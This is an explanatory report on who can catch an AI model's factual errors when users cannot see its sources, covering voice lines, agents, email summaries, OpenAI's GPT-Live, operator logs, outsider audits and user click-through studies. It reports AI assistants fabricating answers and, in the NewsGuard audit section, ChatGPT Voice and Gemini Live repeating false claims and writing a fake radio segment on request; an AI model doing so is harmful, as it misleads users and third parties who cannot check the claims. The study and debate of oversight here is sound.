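# Who Can Catch an AI Model's Errors When Users Cannot See Its Sources

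## Who can see where an AI answer came from

A large language model writes text by predicting what is likely to come next, and it can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one. Companies that build products on such models often connect them to outside sources, such as a web search engine, a set of policy pages, or a customer database. Anyone who can see the source of an answer can check the answer against it. Readers can do this in a chat window that provides links, but on a telephone line, or when software works through a task alone, the company running the system may be the only one who can.

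The *source* of a claim is the document, database entry, recording or tool result from which the model drew it, or should have drawn it. A tool result is whatever another program, such as a booking system, returns when the model calls it. *Provenance* is the record linking a claim in an answer to its source. The *operator* is the organisation that deploys the model in a product or service, whether or not it developed the model. The *end user* is the person who receives the answer or on whose behalf the system acts. Everyone else is an *outsider*, such as an auditor, a regulator, a journalist, a researcher or somebody the answer is about. The *log* is the stored record of a session, with its inputs, retrieved passages, tool calls and outputs.

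### One question in four deployments

Suppose an airline cancels a flight, and a customer asks the airline's assistant how long they have to claim a refund. The airline's current conditions allow 30 days, but the assistant answers 90.

There are two quite different ways for this to happen. The system may have searched, found no page that mentions a deadline, and produced "90 days" anyway. That is a *fabrication*: a claim presented as fact, or as coming from a source, that nothing the system consulted supports. Or the system may have found an old page that the airline forgot to take down, on which the deadline really is 90 days. In that case the answer is *grounded*, meaning that the source the system consulted supports it, whether or not that source is right. The customer misses the deadline either way. But a reviewer who lays the answer next to the retrieved passage will find the fabrication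 and pass the outdated page, because answer and page agree. Finding the second error takes somebody who knows the current conditions. (The comparison can also flag a true answer: a model that made up "30 days" would have fabricated a correct deadline.)

In a **text chat with links**, the system turns the customer's question into a search query, retrieves some passages, and writes an answer with markers that the interface converts into links. OpenAI's guide *Citation Formatting* tells developers to choose which material the model may cite, label it clearly, give the model a citation format to follow, and check the citations before the answer reaches the user. The customer can then open the refund page. But the query and the passage as the system retrieved it usually stay with the operator, and an ordinary link opens the page as it is today. If the airline has since corrected the page, a customer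 who clicks will see 30 days and be unable to tell whether the model invented the 90 or copied it.

OpenAI writes on its help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* that answers using web search "may include citations", warns that these can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and asks users to open a cited source to check that it supports the answer. The number of clicks this takes depends on how the interface is designed. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* has screenshots of a ChatGPT variation in which the reader must open a three-dot menu before reaching the list of sources.

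On a voice line, the customer hears "you have ninety days" and hangs up. The system may have run the same search and found the same passage, and the operator may have the query, the passage and a transcript on file, but the caller has only their memory of what they heard.

An **agent** is a system in which the model carries out a series of steps using tools. Asked to claim the refund, it opens the booking record, looks up the deadline, works out whether the claim is in time, fills in the form and submits it. Each step leaves a tool call and a result in the log, but the customer gets only a confirmation number and perhaps a copy of the form. If the agent instead wrongly takes the deadline to be 14 days, it concludes on day 20 that the customer is too late and files nothing. The customer then has no form to check, and the deadline the agent used may appear only in the log. Some products let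 users see these steps. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, people using GPT-6 Pro have been able to open completed tasks and see what each agent did since October 2026. However, a shared snapshot of a session in Codex, the company's coding agent, leaves out the tool calls.

When a mail app writes a **one-line summary**, the customer can still check the source. Suppose the airline emails its refund conditions and the app condenses them to "Claim your refund within 90 days". The customer can open the original email, though the summary is meant to save them from having to. If the app writes the summary on the phone and stores nothing else, the operator may be unable to reconstruct what happened. On the voice line, the operator can trace the answer but the customer cannot.

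### Three states of provenance

Provenance is *user-checkable* when the person receiving the answer can inspect it. It is *operator-only* when only the organisation running the system can inspect it. It is *unrecorded* when nobody stored it or somebody has since deleted it. OpenAI's Meetings plugin, which takes meeting notes, is close to a pure example of unrecorded provenance. OpenAI deletes the audio once the notes are ready, so nobody can replay it to check whether a participant agreed to an action item.

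The states belong to pieces of evidence, and one product usually holds several of them at once. For the airline example, assuming that the airline keeps a log and that the mail app does not, they fall out roughly like this:

| Evidence | Text chat with links | Voice line | Agent | Email summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which source the system used | User-checkable | Operator-only | Operator-only, unless the product shows its steps | User-checkable |
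| The source as it stood at the time | Operator-only | Operator-only | Operator-only | User-checkable |
| Queries, tool calls and intermediate text | Mostly operator-only | Operator-only | Operator-only, unless the product shows its steps | Unrecorded |

Provenance is user-checkable if users can access it, whether or not they do. For example, if a voice session left a transcript with working links in the customer's account, its provenance would be fully user-checkable even if hardly anyone read the transcript.

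Wording that sounds like sourcing does not count as provenance. "According to our refund policy, you have ninety days" gives the user nothing to open. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) call such wording a verification signifier, as opposed to material support like a link, and measure how often each occurs. They studied 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, from public collections of chatbot conversations running up to October 2025. Among the 368,644 pairs in which the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9% of the answers referred to research, reports, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. Including formatted links and preserved source lists raises the second figure only slightly, since 91.6% of the answers with anything to inspect also had a web address. The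 31.9% comes from matching word patterns, and the collections may have lost links that users saw on their screens, so the true gap was probably smaller, though it would have to be much smaller to change the conclusion.

### A real case: GPT-Live

OpenAI released GPT-Live, the set of models behind ChatGPT's voice feature, on 8 July 2026. According to OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week through features like Voice and Dictation.

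The system's voice model handles the conversation and can listen and speak at the same time. When a question needs a web search or longer reasoning, the voice model passes it to a second, more capable model, keeps the conversation going, and speaks the result when it arrives. At launch the second model was GPT-5.5; since 9 September it can be GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. Uberti and Malkani (2026), two of the engineers, explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that the search runs on a separate path so that a slow tool cannot interrupt the speech. The application server opens a session with the second model when the call starts and loads the conversation so far, before the user has asked for anything that needs that model.

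The refund question goes through more steps than it would in a text chat. Speech becomes a request to the second model, the request becomes a query, and the query returns passages. The second model turns the passages into a result, which the voice model turns into a spoken sentence. Either model can introduce a fabrication. The second model might invent the 90 days, or it might return "30 days", correctly cited, and the voice model might then misstate it. A check that compares only the second model's text with the passages would miss the voice model's error.

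OpenAI did not address citations in the launch post, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI GPT-Live Brings Search Into ChatGPT Voice* pointed out. According to OpenAI's current help page, *ChatGPT Voice*, replies appear as text in the chat while the voice speaks them, and the user can reread the conversation afterwards. Engadget's *How to use ChatGPT's new, more natural Voice Mode for conversations* also describes scrolling down to see the transcript mid-conversation. OpenAI's page does not specify whether that text includes source links. Its help page on web search covers citations at length and voice searches in a few lines, but does not connect the two. Links may well appear, since the voice feature works inside an ordinary chat, but the documentation does not confirm this.

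OpenAI did not report testing whether listeners could tell if an answer was right. Its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, covers disallowed content such as self-harm and sexual material, and has no results on factual accuracy or citations. The launch post reports strong gains on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate information on the web, but this test concerns whether the system gets the right answer, not whether a listener could tell. The system card also says that OpenAI runs automated checks on what the user and the model say during the conversation, and can interrupt a reply. These checks show that OpenAI can examine an answer within seconds, though it uses them to look for unsafe content rather than factual errors.

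The transcript has its own weaknesses as evidence. Uberti and Malkani describe two versions of it: a provisional one for the screen, in which wording, timing and even the speaker can change as more audio comes in, and a final one for the company's analytics log. OpenAI warns users that the transcript is not verbatim. If a customer remembers "ninety" and the text has "thirty", only the audio can settle it, and OpenAI keeps audio clips for 30 days. A customer who believed in a 90-day deadline and came back on day 60 would be too late for that as well. (OpenAI also adds what it calls provenance signals to the audio. These are watermarks that mark the speech as machine-made, and they have no bearing on where a claim in it came from.)

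ChatGPT gives its users less to check in a car. It works with CarPlay, Apple's system for running phone apps on a dashboard, and MacRumors' *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT to CarPlay for Hands-Free Voice Conversations* (2026) reports Apple's instruction that chatbot apps there should not show text or images in response to queries. The rule makes sense for road safety, but it means that users who can check an answer's sources at a desk cannot do so in the car until the drive is over. When a connected app needs the user's approval for an action during a voice conversation on web or mobile, OpenAI requires a tap on the screen instead of a spoken yes, but it has no similar step for facts.

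The voice model can also answer telephone calls. OpenAI opened it to other businesses on 10 September 2026, as announced in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, and lists Twilio, a telephony company, as one way to connect incoming calls. An airline could attach web search or a search of its own files to the second model. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the airline's server can join the running session and receive transcripts of both speakers, a notice each time the voice model delegates a question, and the events from the second model's work. The caller receives none of this. The airline can also replace the second model with its own system, which OpenAI describes as control over the context, execution and results. The airline would then presumably hold the retrieval record and OpenAI the speech, so "operator-only" records can be split between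 two organisations.

According to its developer documentation, OpenAI requires developers who display web results, or information from them, to show the citations as prominent, clickable links. A telephone doesn't display anything, so the rule as worded doesn't apply to answers given over the phone.

### The detection chain

Whether some party catches a given error depends on three things in sequence. The party must be able to reach evidence that would expose it, must actually look, and must recognise the error on looking. As probabilities:

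P(catch) = P(reach) × P(look, given reach) × P(recognise, given reach and look)

Because the probabilities are multiplied, a high probability at one step cannot make up for one near zero at another. As an invented example, suppose every text-chat customer can open the refund page, one in 20 does, and nine in ten of those notice the mismatch. The chance that a customer catches the error is 1 × 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%. If the airline can open every log, reads one in 200, and recognises half of the errors it reads, its chance is 0.25%. If the two were independent, the chance that at least one of them catches the error would be about 4.7%. They are probably not independent, because a deadline that sounds plausible to the customer will also sound plausible to the reviewer, so the combined chance is probably lower.

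For the caller, P(reach) through the system's own record is zero. Callers can still look up the conditions on the airline's website, but then they are doing the work they called to avoid. They may also remember something that doesn't fit the answer, and experiments have tested what people notice by ear alone. A caller who relies on the 90 days shows *overreliance*, which means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong.

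An *automated checker* is a program, usually another model, that compares answers with their logged sources and flags mismatches. It can look at every answer, but it will almost never recognize an error that comes from an outdated refund page, because the answer matches the page in the log.

For an error to be corrected, whoever recognises it must also report it or act on it. A customer who spots the mistake and files within 30 days but tells nobody protects only their own claim, and the next caller will hear "ninety days" again. The *review delay* is the time between the assistant giving an answer and a person or automated checker examining its log. If the airline deletes its logs before anyone examines them, the delay never ends. If a reviewer opens the log on day 40, the airline can still fix its page and its assistant, but this customer's claim lapsed ten days earlier, and they will get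 their money only if the airline contacts them and decides to pay anyway.

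## Four views on who should catch the errors

The detection chain describes what it takes to catch an error but not whose job that is, and people disagree about the answer. Some want sources to reach the user in every medium. Others would leave the work to the operator, bring in outsiders, or restrict what the system may say so that fewer errors need catching. Hardly anyone holds only one of these views. Most of the arguments come from work on text search, government risk scores and company audits, so applying them to a refund call takes some extrapolation.

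### The user

The argument for having the user catch errors begins with what the user stands to lose. A customer who is only curious about refunds loses nothing by hearing "ninety days", but a customer with an expensive booking may lose the price of it, and the two calls can look identical in the airline's log. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists poor insight into who is using a system as a gap in current practice. It quotes a workshop participant who said that having, say, children or doctors as users "changes the stakes".

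The user is also there when the answer arrives. Someone who opens the refund page right after the call can check the answer within a minute or so and wait to act until they have, which a reviewer reading logs cannot do for them.

But users need something to judge an answer against. Łajewska (2024), in *Grounded and Transparent Response Generation for Conversational Information-Seeking Systems*, writes that "users are responsible for judging the completeness, credibility, and accuracy" of what they get, and concludes that designers must give them the tools to do so. If that is right for a chat window, it seems right for the telephone too. The airline would have to text the caller a link to the source passage, for example, and an agent would have to attach the passage to its confirmation number.

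Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, turned this demand into two measurements. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Suppose the airline's chat assistant answers in four sentences and attaches one link to each of three, but only two of the links fully support their sentences. Recall is then 2/4, or 50%, and precision is 2/3, or 67%. Liu and colleagues counted every statement about the outside world as needing a source, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another.

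Liu and colleagues had 34 people assess the answers of four search products in early 2023 and found an average citation recall of 51.5% and precision of 74.5%. Those figures are now out of date, but two other points remain more relevant. The answers that seemed most helpful tended to have the least accurate citations, which suggests that readers can't rely on their impression of an answer instead of opening the source. Liu and colleagues suspected that some products copied closely from web pages, which made their citations accurate but their answers less relevant. They also left out ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which had no in-line citations at the time and would "trivially have low verifiability". An answer given over the telephone has a citation recall of zero for the same reason, however accurate it is.

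Supporters of this view have also produced some of the evidence against it. In *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking*, Łajewska, Spina and colleagues (2024) showed 160 crowd workers ten answers each. Some workers got answers with planted factual errors, one-sided framing or gaps. Most also got an expandable source passage with a link, a confidence score and, where the answer had flaws, a warning about its limitations. For some of these workers, the researchers made the extras flawed too, using as the source the opening of a Wikipedia article on the general topic, which did not support the answer. The planted flaws did not significantly change how factual or fair workers rated an answer. No worker mentioned a mismatched source in their comments. Workers found answers most useful when they came without an explanation.

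This counts against the user view but doesn't refute it. The workers were earning four dollars to rate answers, and nothing in their lives depended on whether the answers were true. According to the argument from stakes, people look harder when something does. An empty comment box is also fairly weak evidence that nobody noticed anything. Still, Łajewska had already concluded from earlier experiments that "simple source attribution is insufficient", because people found factual errors and bad sources harder to spot than bias. She proposes that the system also state how confident it is and what might be wrong with the answer, which is harder for a voice line to do than texting a link.

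### The operator

A defender of the operator view can accept most of this and reply that the customer sees only one call, while the airline has logs of every call and can search them and fix any errors it finds.

In the refund example, the airline is far more likely to catch a mistake that the assistant repeats over many calls. The airline read one log in 200 and recognised half of the errors, so it had a 0.25% chance of catching any single wrong answer. If the assistant makes the same mistake in 500 calls, and every reading is a fresh chance to recognise it, the airline's chance of catching it at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.0025)^500, or about 71%. That estimate is too high, because a reviewer who misses the mistake once will probably miss it again. If there is instead a 50% chance that the reviewer always recognises this mistake and a 50% chance that they never do, the figure drops to 46%,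 half of the 92% chance that the airline reads at least one of the 500 logs.

However, the 0.25% still applies to a deadline that the model invents in only one call. The advantage is greatest for errors that repeat, and an outdated page very reliably causes repeated errors. But comparing an answer with its source will miss errors that come from an outdated page, so the airline also needs a reviewer who knows the current conditions, or a few customers who complain.

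The operator is also better placed to repair errors, since only the airline can take down the old page. But it cannot count on callers to report the page. Users seldom open sources even when they have them, and a participant in a NIST workshop warned that pop-up surveys are "likely to be ignored" by everyone except unhappy customers.

Rao and colleagues, who drew on three workshops and 87 papers, argue for monitoring AI systems after release. Companies test models in controlled settings, but real users do things that no tester thought of, and a model can respond differently to the same input. They call monitoring "a crucial tool" for finding out whether a system works as intended in the real world, and want the findings to inform its design and later tests. They list "Who is responsible for monitoring?" as an open question rather than assigning the job to the operator.

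Operators themselves are less hesitant to take on this work. In February 2026, Amazon vice president Leila Rouhi said of the company's voice assistant Alexa+, "we continually test our models and leverage customer feedback". OpenAI's guide for developers likewise puts the work on the company building the product, telling developers to validate citations before a user sees the answer.

Much of the NIST survey concerns what gets in the way, and several of the obstacles weaken the idea that the operator has everything it needs:

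- The log may be in pieces. Model developers, hosting companies and application builders each have part of the information, as with an airline that holds the retrieval record while OpenAI holds the speech.
- Reliable reference answers, against which a checker could test the source itself, are often late, expensive or missing.
- Logs contain personal data, which limits who may read them and whether the operator may share them.
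- Monitoring costs money and expert time, and competition pushes companies to release products quickly.

One participant raised a problem of a different kind: "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?"

### Outsiders

One view is that outsiders should look for the errors, because an operator that finds them may have to pay for repairs, compensate customers or explain itself to a regulator. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue that a company's own staff and hired consultants are badly placed to scrutinise it, since honest scrutiny can directly conflict with the company's interests. Their examples include the dismissal of Google researchers who had written critiques of large language models. They also cite HireVue, a maker of AI hiring tools, which commissioned an audit of its product and then controlled how the public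 heard about the results.

Evidence from other industries supports them. Raji and colleagues report a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors were more accurate when a common fund paid them than when the audited firm did. Drivers who can choose who inspects their car choose lenient inspectors. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. There is no obvious reason why letting the audited party pick and pay its auditor would have different effects for language models, though none of these studies examined them. Raji and colleagues conclude that an audit by someone the company selects, pays and briefs may be "functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit", meaning a company's audit of itself.

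They also consider people affected by a system they never use. Suppose the assistant falsely tells a caller that a particular travel agent has lost its licence. The agent doesn't hear the call, and the caller has little reason to check the claim on the agent's behalf. The airline is unlikely to receive a complaint, because nobody who could complain knows about the error. A person in the agent's position depends on somebody else testing the system.

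Outsiders disagree about how much access such testing requires. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the system inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access gives a full view. Outside-the-box access covers information about how a company built and runs the system, such as training data, deployment details and the findings of its own tests. For fabrications, information about deployment probably matters more than the model's internals. Session logs would seem to fall under outside-the-box access, though Casper and colleagues do not mention them.

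Casper and colleagues expect companies to resist audits. Unless the law requires otherwise, they write, developers have "strong incentives to limit access", because a thorough audit could reveal weak performance or careless risk management and lead to bad publicity or lawsuits. They think the usual objection, that auditors might leak trade secrets, can be managed with secure rooms on the company's premises, restricted remote access and confidentiality contracts like those financial auditors already sign. They also warn that a superficial audit can be worse than none, since it may persuade the public to trust a system that nobody has properly examined.

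*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a milder case, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and acknowledging that deeper access carries more risk. In the refund example, a journalist could do black-box testing by calling the airline's line 500 times, asking about the deadline in different ways, and comparing the replies with the published conditions. This would expose an invented deadline and an outdated one equally well, without access to logs. It wouldn't show whether a wrong deadline was invented or outdated, or what the assistant had told any real customer. It would also probably miss a fabrication that occurs in one call in 10,000. As Casper and colleagues point out, queries can show that a failure exists but not that there are none. Testers can also run into legal trouble. Raji and colleagues recount that researchers at New York University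 received a cease-and-desist order while studying how Facebook delivers advertisements.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) disputes another part of the operator's case, the assumption that a person who reviews a machine's output will notice when it is wrong. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on this kind of oversight, and compared what they require of people with research on what people can do. Most of the research suggests that people defer to bad advice from a machine and override good advice. The policies therefore create a "false sense of security" and shift the blame for errors onto front-line staff who had no say in choosing the system. Green proposes that agencies instead justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before using it.

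Green's argument may not fully apply here, because it concerns judgement at the moment of a decision, such as a judge weighing a risk score before setting bail. Somebody comparing a spoken "ninety" with a "30" on a page has an easier task and more time. And if people are bad at catching errors, outside auditors will have the same weakness. But the demand for evidence still applies. Anyone who proposes to rely on reviewers, inside the company or outside it, should first show that those reviewers can find errors.

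### Prevention

Green also says that if an algorithm needs constant correction and nobody can improve it enough, "the appropriate remedy is to stop using the algorithm". Most people who favour prevention want the less drastic step of confining the system to vetted sources, or having it decline when it has no good answer.

Their main argument is that a log review happens after the answer, which may be too late to help the customer. Once a customer's claim has lapsed, it makes little difference to them whether the airline's reviewer, a regulator or a newspaper finds the mistake. Every step of the detection chain also misses some errors, while withholding an answer leaves no error to detect. The argument is stronger for speech than for text, because callers have no source to open and the operator may be unable to reach them afterwards.

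Declining requires the system to estimate whether its sources contain an answer. In the method Łajewska describes, a classifier judges whether each sentence in the retrieved passages contains an answer to the question. The system combines those judgements into an estimate for each passage, then combines the estimates for the top-ranked passages. If the final estimate is low, the system can report that it found no answer instead of composing one. This might well have kept it from telling the customer "90 days" in the version of the refund case where no page mentions a deadline. It would not have helped in the version with the outdated page, because that page does contain an answer. Vetting might not have helped either, since few sources on an airline's refund policy are more reputable than the airline's own website.

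#### The NewsGuard audit of voice assistants

On 19 February 2026 NewsGuard, which rates news sites for reliability, published a test of three voice assistants, and it presents the test as evidence for prevention. In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) took 20 false claims from the company's database, five each on health, US politics, global news and foreign disinformation. They tested ChatGPT Voice, Google's Gemini Live and Alexa+ with three prompts per claim, or 60 per assistant. They asked whether the claim was true (the "innocent" prompt), asked why or how it happened as if it were true ("leading"), and requested a script presenting it as fact ("malign").

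| False claims repeated | ChatGPT Voice | Gemini Live | Alexa+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent prompt | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leading prompt | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Malign prompt | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| All prompts | 13 of 60 (22%) | 14 of 60 (23%) | 0 of 60 |

NewsGuard's page gives conflicting figures for the share of claims that ChatGPT and Gemini repeated under malign prompts. Its opening sentence puts ChatGPT at 45% and Gemini at 50%, but a later passage reverses them. The later passage is right, because only its figures match NewsGuard's totals. NewsGuard's chart, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods* reproduces, puts ChatGPT at 5% on innocent prompts and 10% on leading ones, or one and two answers out of 20. Adding ten for malign prompts gives the 13 that NewsGuard reports. For Gemini, one, four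 and nine add up to the reported 14.

The audit measures whether an assistant will repeat a falsehood that someone gives it, not whether it will make one up. When a tester asked for a radio segment on the false claim that children of Ukrainian oligarchs were among the victims of a fire in a Swiss ski resort, ChatGPT and Gemini both produced one. The tester supplied the claim and knew it was false, so the people at risk were those who might hear the recording later. In the refund call, the assistant is the first to mention 90 days, and an assistant could invent a deadline like this even if it rejected all 20 of NewsGuard's claims.

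The three products performed almost identically on the innocent prompts, which come closest to ordinary use. ChatGPT and Gemini each slipped once in 20 questions, and Alexa+ didn't slip at all. If Alexa+ had the same underlying slip rate of 5%, it would have about a 36% chance of answering all 20 without a slip. Most of its advantage comes from the malign prompts, where the gap is far too large to be luck.

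NewsGuard concludes in its subtitle that access to accurate news sources "can prevent bots from spreading false claims". Rouhi gave NewsGuard a similar explanation, citing Amazon's partnerships with the Associated Press, Reuters, The New York Times, more than 200 local newspapers and others. But Rouhi also mentioned "comprehensive guardrails", and a rule against writing fake news bulletins would block many malign prompts whatever sources the assistant had. Blachez and colleagues themselves note that the companies disclose too little about their systems, "making it hard to explain the differences in the audit results". Alexa+ shows that a commercial voice assistant can consistently refuse such requests, but nobody outside Amazon can tell how much of that is due to its news partnerships.

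#### What declining costs

The scoring also doesn't penalize assistants for refusing to answer. NewsGuard sorted responses into those that debunked the claim, those that avoided answering, and those that repeated it, and counted only the last kind as failures. An assistant that replied "I can't help you with that" to everything would have matched Alexa+'s perfect score, though Alexa+ itself often explained why a claim was false. NewsGuard reports no matching test with true claims, which would have shown how often each assistant declines to answer a question it could have answered.

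Liu and colleagues have some older figures on how often products decline to answer. Of their four products, NeevaAI gave no answer to 22.7% of 1,450 queries, while the other three declined fewer than 0.5%. NeevaAI could decline more often because its answers appeared on an ordinary page of search results, which users could still read when they got no answer. The other products were conversational and had to reply with something. A telephone caller has no search results to use instead, so a refusal leaves them with nothing unless the airline can transfer them to a member of staff. Liu and colleagues did not find that NeevaAI did better on the queries it answered, as it might have if it had skipped the hard ones.

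Whether declining is worth it depends on how well the system picks the questions to decline. Suppose the airline's assistant gets 1,000 refund questions and would answer 30 of them wrong. If it declines 227 at random, it avoids about seven errors and withholds about 220 correct answers. If it could predict its errors perfectly, it could decline just those 30 and withhold no correct answers. Real systems fall between these two cases, and an assistant confined to vetted sources has the same problem when the answer isn't in them.

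### Where the four views part

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much trouble a company may fairly put its customers to. Most of it turns on questions of fact:

- **Do people check sources when they have them?** The user view needs a good number of them to, at least when the stakes are high. If they don't, links on every answer would change little.
- **What can a listener notice without any source?** If people can hear that something is off, a phone line without links is less dangerous than it looks. If they can't, the work falls to someone else.
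- **What do operators record, and how soon does anyone read it?** The operator's advantage over the user exists only if the log does, and only if somebody or some program gets to it while a correction is still of use.
- **Can a reviewer recognise a fabrication with the record in front of them?** The operator view depends on this, and so does the case for giving outsiders access to logs. Green's evidence is a reason for doubt.
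- **Who found the errors that the public knows about?** A record of operators finding and announcing their own mistakes would weaken the case for outsiders, and a record of journalists and customers finding them would strengthen it.
- **What makes an operator look for errors and disclose them?** Supporters of the operator view expect the wish for a working product to be enough, while Raji and Casper and their colleagues expect it to fail whenever the findings would be embarrassing.
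- **How many errors do vetted sources and refusals prevent, and how many good answers do they cost?** Prevention is attractive if a system can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong, and expensive if it can't.

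## Do users catch errors when sources are shown

A voice line that gives no links loses only the checking that links would have prompted. If most people opened links and noticed when a source didn't match the answer, that loss would be large and someone else would have to make up for it. If hardly anyone did, callers would have about as little protection from errors as people reading a chat window.

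### An experiment with 308 people

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tests most directly whether users catch errors when sources are shown. In August 2024, the researchers gave 308 US adults eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with a response from "Theta", a fictitious AI system whose responses the researchers had prepared using ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Theta answered four questions correctly and four incorrectly. In each group of four, one response gave only the answer, one added a paragraph of explanation, one added three clickable sources, and one added both. Participants did not know how often Theta was right. They could open the sources, but the researchers asked them not to search the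 web themselves.

| Participants who answered correctly | Bare answer | Explanation only | Sources only | Explanation and sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Theta was wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| When Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |

Adding sources to a wrong answer that had no explanation raised the share of people who got the question right by ten percentage points. When the wrong answer included an explanation, sources raised that share by only about six points, from 17.2% to 23.1%. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Chat products usually explain their answers at some length, so six points is probably the better estimate of how much that share falls when a product removes its links but keeps its explanations.

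Users would catch more errors if they saw sources without explanations, but they would also reject more correct answers. On these figures, they do better overall with both sources and explanations once the system is right more than about 57% of the time.

The differences between the table's columns are more informative than the levels, because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer. Even when Theta gave only an answer, people agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the wrong answers sounded better. A customer with no prior idea about refund deadlines might be easier to correct than these participants.

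Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source in the four questions that offered them. Another 45 clicked in all four, and 74 clicked in one to three. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not click. The researchers randomised who saw sources, but participants chose whether to click, so the gap may partly reflect more careful people clicking more, or people clicking when they already had doubts.

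Even taken at face value, 37.0% is low. The sources were real and relevant and tended to be accurate, yet nearly two-thirds of the people who opened one still got the question wrong. People opened a source for 25% of the wrong answers that had one, and they answered correctly in 37% of those cases. Multiplying these two steps of the detection chain gives about 9% of those wrong answers, including some cases where the person would have been right anyway. The invented refund example assumed that nine in ten customers who open the page notice the mismatch. That now looks too high, even though a deadline on a refund page is easier to find than a continent's population.

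Some errors were visible without any source because three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. On the Brazil question, Theta answered yes and then gave the populations as about 213 million and 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants answered correctly 30.3% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it was consistent. The 30.3% figure is nearly as high as the result for sources alone, but it rests on three questions, and the contradictions arose by accident, so those questions may have been easier for other reasons. A spoken explanation can still contain a contradiction, though noticing it by ear is a different task from noticing it on a page.

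### How often people click outside the laboratory

People check sources more when somebody is watching. Kim's participants, whose only task was to answer questions, opened sources for 26% of the responses that offered them. The rate was 64% in an earlier part of the same project, in which 16 people used ChatGPT on a video call while describing their thoughts to a researcher.

Users check sources far less often when nobody asks them to. For Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, 900 US adults let researchers record their browsing in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its results. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to these pages. They also clicked on ordinary search results less often when there was a summary (8% of visits, against 15% without one) and ended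 their browsing session more often (26% against 16%). In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the same data and found that both differences remained after they accounted for the type of query and each person's habits. They note that this doesn't show the summaries caused the differences.

Pew's 1% figure is probably a little low. Pew counted clicks on only the first three cited links, and 88% of the summaries cited three or more. It also reran the searches in April to see what the summaries contained, so it would have missed a click on a link that had changed by then. On a phone, the sources may stay hidden until the user taps "Show more".

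Surveys give much higher figures. In a representative UK survey by Ipsos for the AOP, a publishers' association, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one media link in a response (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*). The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode, Google's chat-style search.

Much of this gap arises because Pew's 1% is a share of visits, while the survey figures are shares of people. Roughly 520 of Pew's participants saw a summary, and together they made 12,593 searches that produced one, or about 24 each. If every such search had an independent 1% chance of a click, about 21% of those people would have clicked at least once during the month (1 − 0.99^24). The real share was probably lower, because some people click much more than others. The rest of the gap presumably reflects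 the difference between what people intend to do and what they do. A survey question also draws attention to the links, whereas most searches concern things people wouldn't bother to verify.

Neither figure directly measures whether users check claims. People also follow links to read more or to buy something, and they can check a claim by opening a different site. According to Reeves, about a third of users feel no need to click when they completely trust a source, and about the same share when they completely distrust it. A user who doesn't click may therefore have already rejected the answer.

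In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rate the answers, some of which had numbered citations. Participants checked the citations on 9.8% of the answers that had them, where "checking" meant holding the mouse over the number to see the web address. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems. Even with that task, the students clicked on references only about 12% of the time with ChatGPT and less with the others. The sample is very small, but the result agrees with those of the larger studies.

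*Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) tested whether a better layout would help. Its 394 participants researched an essay on a controversial topic with a chatbot that showed its sources in one of four ways or not at all. When the source details were always on screen, each person hovered over them about 24 to 27 times, compared with four or five times when the details were hidden. Some of those extra hovers may be the mouse passing over a larger target. Clicks averaged less than one per person in every layout and were rarest, at 0.32, when hovering brought up a preview, perhaps because the preview told people enough.

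| Study | What people were doing | What counts as looking | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Their own Google searches | Clicking one of the first three links in a summary | 1% of visits |
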